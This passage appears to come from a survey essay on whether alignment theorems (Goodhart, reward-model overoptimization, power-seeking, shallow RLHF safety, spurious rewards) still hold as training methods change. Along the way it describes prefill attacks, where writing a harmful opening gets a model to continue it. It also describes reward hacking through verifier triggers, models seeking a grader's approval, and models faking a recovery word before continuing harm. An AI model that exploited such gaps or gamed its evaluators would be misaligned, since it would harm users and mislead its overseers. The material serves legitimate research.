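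Distillation did expand coverage in Yue and colleagues' tests, but the student there learned from solutions that a stronger model had written. In the multi-teacher distillation of 2026, the student writes its own responses, so it may be less likely to see a solution it would never have produced.

### Rewards that contain no information

If the starting model already has most of the ability, the reward may matter less than the theory assumes. The clearest sign of this is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards. But *Spurious Rewards* reports that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

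The paper attributes the gain to the cap on how much each update may change a word's probability. Suppose the cap is 20%. A word with a probability of 2% reaches the upper cap at 2.4%, but a word at 90% can never reach it, because its cap would be 108%. Random rewards push words up and down equally often. Once a rare word has passed its upper cap, further upward pushes have no effect, but downward ones still do. This doesn't happen to common words, so habits that were already frequent become more frequent. Qwen often reasoned by writing computer code that it couldn't run. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and in this model those answers tended to be right.

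Other researchers doubt this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards the cap mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and carries little useful signal. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training activates memorized answers. Benchmark contamination would fit this proposal, and Gupta and Joshi, who consider the question open, report that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

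Memorized test answers are unlikely to be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a partly trained OLMo-2 model strings of random tokens in place of questions, along with an instruction to solve the maths problem and show its reasoning. It then rewarded the model's answers by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems it hadn't trained on rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction produced a very different result. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't confined to one family of models.

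Theorems in preference theory bound the loss from errors in the reward, but they don't explain why a reward with no information here produced most of the gain that a perfect one did. A developer who sees a score rise can't conclude that the reward was good without running a control, such as training with random rewards.

### Training signal after the harm is settled

Safety training seems to affect mainly the first few words of a response. If an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model, the model often continues it. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual training objective encourages this focus on the opening words. The theorem depends closely on that objective, which gives each finished response a harm score between 0 and 1 and minimizes the average score plus a KL penalty.

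Let $h_t$ be the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens. The gradient of average harm, which is the direction in which training adjusts the network, turns out to be

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\ \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr)\bigr],$$

where the covariance is over the choice of token $t$, given the tokens before it. The proof has three steps:

1. Write the final harm as its average plus the changes in expected harm at each token.
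2. Multiply each change by the gradient for each token. The products average to zero unless the change and the gradient belong to the same token. Earlier changes are already fixed, and later ones average to zero.
3. If the first $k$ tokens settle the harm, there are no changes after token $k$. Later tokens therefore contribute nothing.

For example, a model might begin its response with "Sure" or "Sorry" with equal probability. If "Sure" always leads to a harm of 1 and "Sorry" to a harm of 0, the first word receives a gradient of 0.25 with respect to the log-odds of "Sure", and the second word receives none. If half of the responses that begin with "Sure" turn into a refusal at the second word, the first two words each receive a gradient of 0.125.

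Harm is rarely determined so exactly, but Young also proves that the gradient at a token is small whenever that token has little influence on harm. A more serious limitation is that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first word can also change later words. Young acknowledges that the theorem describes which tokens contribute to the gradient, and that these may differ from the tokens where behaviour changes.

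Better optimization or more data of the same kind wouldn't void the result, and neither would replacing a reward model with a checker that scores the whole response. Some changes of objective would:

- A score that gives credit for stopping or correcting course makes harm depend on later words.
- Fine-tuning on demonstrations and distillation both compare probabilities at every token. Much of the last stage of the 2026 recipes therefore falls outside the theorem, although a teacher that can't recover from a bad opening has little to pass on.

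If an agent's harmful act would come in the last of a hundred steps, the theorem still holds but no longer implies shallow training, because whether the agent causes harm isn't determined until the end.

Young uses the theorem to propose a new objective, which penalizes the model at every position in a set of harmful openings for failing to produce a word, such as "Sorry", that begins a recovery. After the point where the harm is determined, a penalty of weight $\mu$ adds $\mu$ to the log-odds of recovery (or less at later positions, if the designer discounts them). With $\mu = 5$, a recovery probability of 1% becomes 60%, but one of 0.01% becomes only 1.5%, so the remedy also depends on how likely the starting policy already is to recover. The objective also uses a word as a proxy for a change of course, so a model could learn to write "Sorry" and then continue the harmful response.

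## Which kinds of assumptions carried results from one training method to the next

Young's theorem about the opening words of a response depends on one particular training objective, while the Goodhart taxonomy makes almost no assumptions. Most of the other results fall between the two.

| Case | Main assumption | Training change that strained it | Still true? | Assumptions still fit? | Still predicts? | Still used? |
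|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart taxonomy | A metric stands in for a goal; in the regressional formula, its errors are independent | Policies that learn to trigger a checker's errors | Yes | Categories yes, independence often not | Rarely | As vocabulary |
| Overoptimization curves | A fixed proxy, and a distance that tracks how hard training optimizes it | Exact checkers, long reasoning, judges revised mid-run | The square-root limit, yes; the fitted curve, not near zero | Partly | The rise and fall, but not where the peak is | As a warning |
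| Imperfect objectives | An optimizer strong enough to exploit any gap in the objective | Bounded rewards, objectives that change during training | Yes, after one correction | Partly | The direction of some failures, but not their size | Mostly in arguments |
| Power-seeking | Goals spread evenly over rearrangements of the rewards | Pretraining, which favours some goals | Yes | No | Barely tested | In arguments about risk |
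| Off-switch game | An agent that is unsure what a person wants and maximizes expected value | Training on a score, with nobody to ask | Yes | Only in purpose-built agents | Not tested | In teaching, and as a design rule |
| Generalization bounds | Independent examples and few possible models | Networks large enough to fit random labels | Yes | For a fixed or compressed model | Sometimes | Test sets yes, other bounds little |
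| Preference learning | Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a KL penalty | Answer checkers, and dropping the penalty | Yes | In some conversational stages | Coverage, yes | DPO widely, then much less |

Nearly all the results in the table are still true, so truth alone hardly distinguishes the cases. The entries on whether results are used are the least certain, because laboratories rarely credit a theorem when they describe a training recipe. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but they concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

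### Seven kinds of assumption

One theorem can combine a sturdy assumption with a fragile one, so it helps to sort the assumptions themselves:

- How the proxy relates to the true reward. Independent errors described coin-flip noise in a checker but not the "python" trigger. Heavy-tailed errors became impossible once developers switched to scores between 0 and 1.
- The structure of outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that attributes compete for a limited resource, and Turner and colleagues need staying on to leave more end states open than shutting down. These are claims about the world, so a new training algorithm doesn't disturb them. They do depend on how someone divides the world into outcomes, as Thorstad's Dreamland made clear.
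- How the agent decides. Exact maximization never described trained networks well, and no mainstream pipeline builds the uncertain agent of the off-switch game.
- A probability measure over goals. Nobody had data to support an even spread of goals in 2019, and pretraining has made it less plausible.
- The size of the model class and the sampling of data. Size was already a problem in 2016. Independent sampling has lasted better, because developers can still write fresh test problems.
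- The form of human feedback. The Bradley–Terry model mattered while people's comparisons supplied the reward, and stopped mattering wherever a program supplied it.
- One particular loss. DPO's derivation fails without the KL penalty. The hallucination bound also relies on a single loss, that of pretraining.

The hallucination bound shows that a narrow assumption can be quite safe if it concerns a training stage that developers keep. Assumptions are also more useful when developers can test them. They can measure a model's calibration, estimate coverage with pass@k and easily see whether a reward has an upper bound, but nobody knows how to check whether a network's goal was drawn uniformly at random. Such checks don't make an assumption last, but they let people notice when it stops holding.

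### Is it enough that training optimizes a proxy?

Every training recipe since 2016 has optimized a score that stands in for what people want. The assumption that training does this may hold for future recipes too, but nothing follows from it alone, because the score might match what people want exactly. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a sound proof checker, which rewards exactly what people want when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem.

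Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come closest to a theorem that holds across training methods. They start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny: quality has several dimensions, evaluation doesn't capture all of them, the model responds to evaluation, and its effort is finite. They conclude that a model will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses, whether developers use RLHF, DPO or anything else.

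Suppose designers care equally about accuracy and brevity, the evaluator scores only accuracy, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it. Total quality is highest when effort is split evenly. If the evaluator's score and the designers' real goals influence the model equally, accuracy has twice the weight of brevity, and the model puts 80% of its effort into accuracy. Total quality is then about 5% below its maximum. If the evaluator's score has only a tenth of the influence, the split is 55 to 45 and the loss is about 0.1%. The theorem guarantees some loss in both cases, but a developer would care only about the 5% loss.

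The proof also needs an assumption that Wang and Huang call behavioral regularity, which isn't among the axioms. Under this assumption, the model maximizes a mixture of the evaluator's weights and the designers' weights, and the evaluator gives no weight to the qualities it misses. The result comes from this assumption. For example, an evaluator that outputs only the sum of accuracy and brevity satisfies the axioms, because it reports one number for two qualities, yet a model that maximizes this number splits its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang regard a single overall score as the worst case because it discards the most information, but a score can discard information and still rank every response correctly. The harm comes from errors in the score, which depend on the pipeline.

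Training sometimes breaks an assumption that looks independent of it. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) analyses imperfect verifiers by assuming a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the outcomes the verifier reports and the true ones. If a trigger such as "python" makes the verifier accept wrong answers, the divergence can still be tiny while the trigger is rare. But if a policy learns to use the trigger every time, the verifier accepts everything. When only 0.6% of those answers are correct, the divergence reaches $\ln(1/0.006) \approx 5.1$ nats.

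Assuming little about the training algorithm helps a result last, but whether the result still applies depends on its other assumptions. A result can also last without mentioning a proxy, as the hallucination bound and the guarantee for a fixed model on fresh test problems have.

### Do impossibility results outlast guarantees?

A guarantee applies only when all its conditions hold, and frontier training rarely meets them all, so impossibility results and lower bounds might last longer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supports this. It studies agents that plan inside a world model, a learned simulation of how the environment responds to their actions, and analyzes when an inaccurate simulation makes the worse of two policies look better.

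Skalse and colleagues' impossibility theorem has a counterpart for world models. If the set of policies is large enough, any two world models that rank policies differently, and neither of which ranks them all as equal, will rank some pair in opposite orders. Their more hopeful result, that a finite set of policies always allows a safe and useful simplification, does not hold for world models. The paper gives a counterexample that meets all the original conditions and a few more. It recovers a guarantee only by tolerating small errors and limiting how far ahead the agent plans.

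The original proof of the impossibility theorem did not carry over, though. A policy's value is a linear function of the rewards but not of the probabilities in a world model, so the paper needed a more general argument.

Whether a result is an impossibility result or a guarantee does not determine whether it carries over to a new training method. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) has a theorem called "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability", about models that promise to follow instructions on how to do a task and then don't. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the model's text, while the user's benefit depends only on what the model does. Agentic training that inspects the commands a model ran would break the first assumption, so the theorem would no longer apply. Catastrophic Goodhart is also an impossibility result, and its premise stopped holding once rewards were bounded. In contrast,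 a guarantee based on 150 fresh test problems holds for any model that developers fix in advance, however it was trained.

Impossibility results and guarantees both need all of their conditions to hold, so the usual reason for expecting impossibility results to last is wrong as stated. A better reason is that an impossibility result needs only one bad case. If a new pipeline lets policies do more, that case still exists, while a guarantee has new cases to cover. A pipeline that rules cases out, as capping rewards at 1 did, can remove the bad case and leaves a guarantee with fewer cases to cover. Most changes since 2016 have let policies do more, through longer outputs, more tools and weaker limits on how far training can move the policy, which probably explains why impossibility results have held up well.

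### Must a lasting result be vague?

The Goodhart taxonomy fits almost any proxy failure but predicts few of them. The result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) is also general but of little use for prediction. The paper proves that if proxies may deviate even slightly from human values, some permitted proxy leads to catastrophe once an agent optimizes it hard enough. This holds for nearly any measure of deviation but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. The proxy used in the proof is "not particularly natural", and according to the paper, the most natural proxies are likely to be well aligned if the limit on deviation is strict.

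The main counterexample is the square-root law of Aouad and colleagues, which holds for any training algorithm and is nearly exact for best-of-n sampling with a perfect proxy. The part of the limit that depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, is the same whether the labels are noisy or exact and regardless of how developers fit the reward model. If the share of responses relevant to each prompt stays fixed as $M$ grows, the limit and the best known construction differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$.

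The law can be both general and quantitative because it summarizes everything about the training method in one measured number, the KL divergence $K$. The taxonomy has no such number. The law is specific, but $K$ is a poor guide in long reasoning, and the limit doesn't predict the later fall in true reward. Simon and colleagues hope for more results of roughly this form. They want a "mechanics" of learning that describes coarse averages, and they prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

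Precise results could also fail to transfer. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ published in 2022 did not transfer, and neither did DPO's derivation, because their numbers or formulas were specific to one set-up.

### Hindsight, citations and continuity

These comparisons all have a selection problem, because the seven cases are all work that people still discuss, which leaves out forgotten theorems. The cases include clear failures, such as capacity bounds for neural networks, but they can't show what share of results survives. To estimate that share, someone would have to list a year's theorems and predict which ones will still apply after the next change in training.

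Continued citation of a result is also poor evidence that later work relies on it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites the taxonomy, Skalse and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues together, and describes their shared finding as a gap that "widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy". But Skalse and colleagues' theorem includes no measure of pressure, and whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies as well as the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with formalizing reward hacking as optimization that strictly lowers the true reward. Their theorem's definition requires only that the proxy misrank some pair of policies, so this description is closer to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the same three works to argue that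 finite feedback can't guarantee that a model learns the intended objective, although only Gao and colleagues varied the amount of feedback.

These papers use the older work as background, so the slips hardly matter for their purposes. But a reader who counted citations would overestimate how much later work relies on the theorem, because these papers mostly mention it without using its result. Advice can also persist after the training practice it was meant for has changed. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues described a limit on KL divergence from a reference policy as a consensus recipe in the research, more than a year after many developers had removed the KL penalty from their reasoning training.

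A different objection is that training has changed less than the list of recipes suggests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fit pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning into one formula, and at that level of description training has not changed since 2016. In each method, developers search a family of networks for one with a low expected loss, and for reasoning the loss is the negative of the reward.

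This is fair, and it explains why the broadest results look durable. However, that formula doesn't capture the changes that decided the seven cases, which were changes in whether the reward has an upper bound, whether a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and whether a person is available to answer questions. A change also doesn't test a theorem if it leaves the theorem's assumptions untouched. Dropping the KL penalty couldn't have invalidated Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, because they don't involve one.

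### What researchers expect to carry over

*Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, an essay from early 2022, advises researchers to look for principles that will hold even when their proofs no longer apply. Its example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which derives conservation laws from the symmetries of physical laws. Noether proved it for classical physics. The principle carried over to quantum mechanics, where it arguably became simpler, although her proof did not carry over. The world-model result is a small example of the same pattern in alignment theory. The essay also predicted that the next paradigm in AI was less than five years away, and reasoning models arrived in under three. Its advice on identifying lasting principles, which is to trust your instincts and favour simplicity and generality, is less helpful, because the taxonomy is both simple and general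 but still left out the starting policy.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, is much more pessimistic about evidence from current systems. It argues that the classic alignment worries concern agents that plan towards goals as people do, and that language models aren't such agents, so studying them would reveal almost nothing about the agents in question. It also argues that language models trained with the methods of the time would stay safe at any scale, for the same reason that they would never make great discoveries, and that any change that enabled such discoveries would also make the models unsafe.

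A critical review of the essay points out that "language model" is too vague for this, because it isn't clear which kinds of fine-tuning count. Later training has strengthened that objection. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved mathematical reasoning, and in one OpenAI run it also made a model more inclined to pursue its grader's approval. Either the systems of 2026 are no longer the kind the essay was about, or that category never had a sharp boundary. The reviewer agrees, however, that success at aligning existing models doesn't show that alignment is easy. The theories that predict catastrophe also predict roughly what we see now, because current systems don't yet face complex goals, unfamiliar situations and the chance of irreversible mistakes all at once.

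Other researchers expect much of the work on language models to transfer, even to quite different systems. Behavioural tests need only a system's outputs, and experiments that plant a bad habit and then try to detect it need only a system that people can train. Research on written reasoning would transfer least, since a future system may not reason in text. This argument applies to experimental methods but not to theorems. Researchers can rerun a test on a new architecture and get a result about that system, whereas a theorem applied to the wrong system fails without visible sign.

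A third group thinks that language models have removed some older worries, such as the need to write out human values by hand. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says that in early 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10%, and that he has since lowered it to 1 to 5%. But his largest estimate in 2024, 20 to 25%, was for long reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world, which would reward gathering resources and power. He still considers this the most worrying route to misalignment and thinks the field has barely encountered it, because few developers had trained models on such tasks.

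A commenter on the essay disagreed that there is so little evidence, noting that the intelligence of current systems "doesn't always look like ruthless optimization". The alignment researcher Jan Leike takes Hubinger's side in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, describing current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. The table gives some support to both views. Pretraining made an even spread of goals implausible, which weakened the worry based on counting goals. The worry about long tasks doesn't rely on counting, and the agentic recipes of 2026 bring training closer to such tasks, though repairing software for six hours is still a long way from running a company.

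In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. The fear is that methods with no theory behind them will stop working just when it matters. He would most like theorems about how a model behaves on prompts unlike any in its training.

### Auditing a new theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework is a step in that direction. In their motivating example, a car that learns by imitating human drivers can improve its average score by predicting routine driving on wide roads more accurately, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. They therefore replace the single objective with many separate requirements, each with its own loss, kind of example and threshold for an acceptable loss, so that imitating people better than required can't make up for collisions.

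Their first theorem applies to a model that developers have already trained on some of the requirements and now want to check on the rest. Each requirement gets a score, which is the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The misalignment gap is the average score over all requirements minus the average over those used in training. To estimate this gap to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

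$$N = \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ new requirements, with } k = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ examples of each,}$$

both rounded up, and to make the same number of draws from the training requirements. The $N$ draws average out differences between requirements. The $k$ examples limit a bias within each one. If a loss is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the threshold is one half, the true violation is zero, but ten examples will give an average squared violation of 0.0125 by luck alone.

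With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this takes 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples in all. That is a loose guarantee, because the average score would also be 0.1 if the model missed every threshold by 0.32. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. (A second estimator in the paper needs far fewer examples when $\varepsilon$ is small.)

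The theorem assumes nothing about the model's size or how it was trained, so a switch from RLHF to RLVR or distillation doesn't affect it. Its remaining assumptions, including two that are implicit in the mathematics, are more open to doubt.

| Assumption | Training change that would break it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1 | None, since the evaluator chooses them | Keep |
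| The model is fixed before the evaluation | Continual updates after release | Strike out |
| The new requirements had no influence on the model | Adding failed requirements to the next training run | Strike out |
| Examples are independent draws | Agents that carry memories from one task to the next | Strike out |
| The measured loss is the real loss | Training against the same AI judge that the evaluation uses | Strike out |
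| The requirements represent what people want | Training the model to use new tools | Strike out |

Five of the six assumptions fail, but developers can restore four of them because they control the evaluation, even when they can't control what training does to the model. They can freeze a copy of the model, write new requirements, clear the agent's memory between tasks and use a different judge. But a company that updated its model every week and fed each evaluation's failures back into training would need about 182,000 new requirements a year, even at the loose setting.

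The assumption that the requirements represent what people want is much harder to repair, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave it open. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom suggests why new tools would make it less likely to hold. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that don't show up in either tool alone, and ten tools make 45 pairs while a hundred make 4,950. If the list of requirements was written for ten tools, no number of draws from it can reveal a failure that involves the other ninety.
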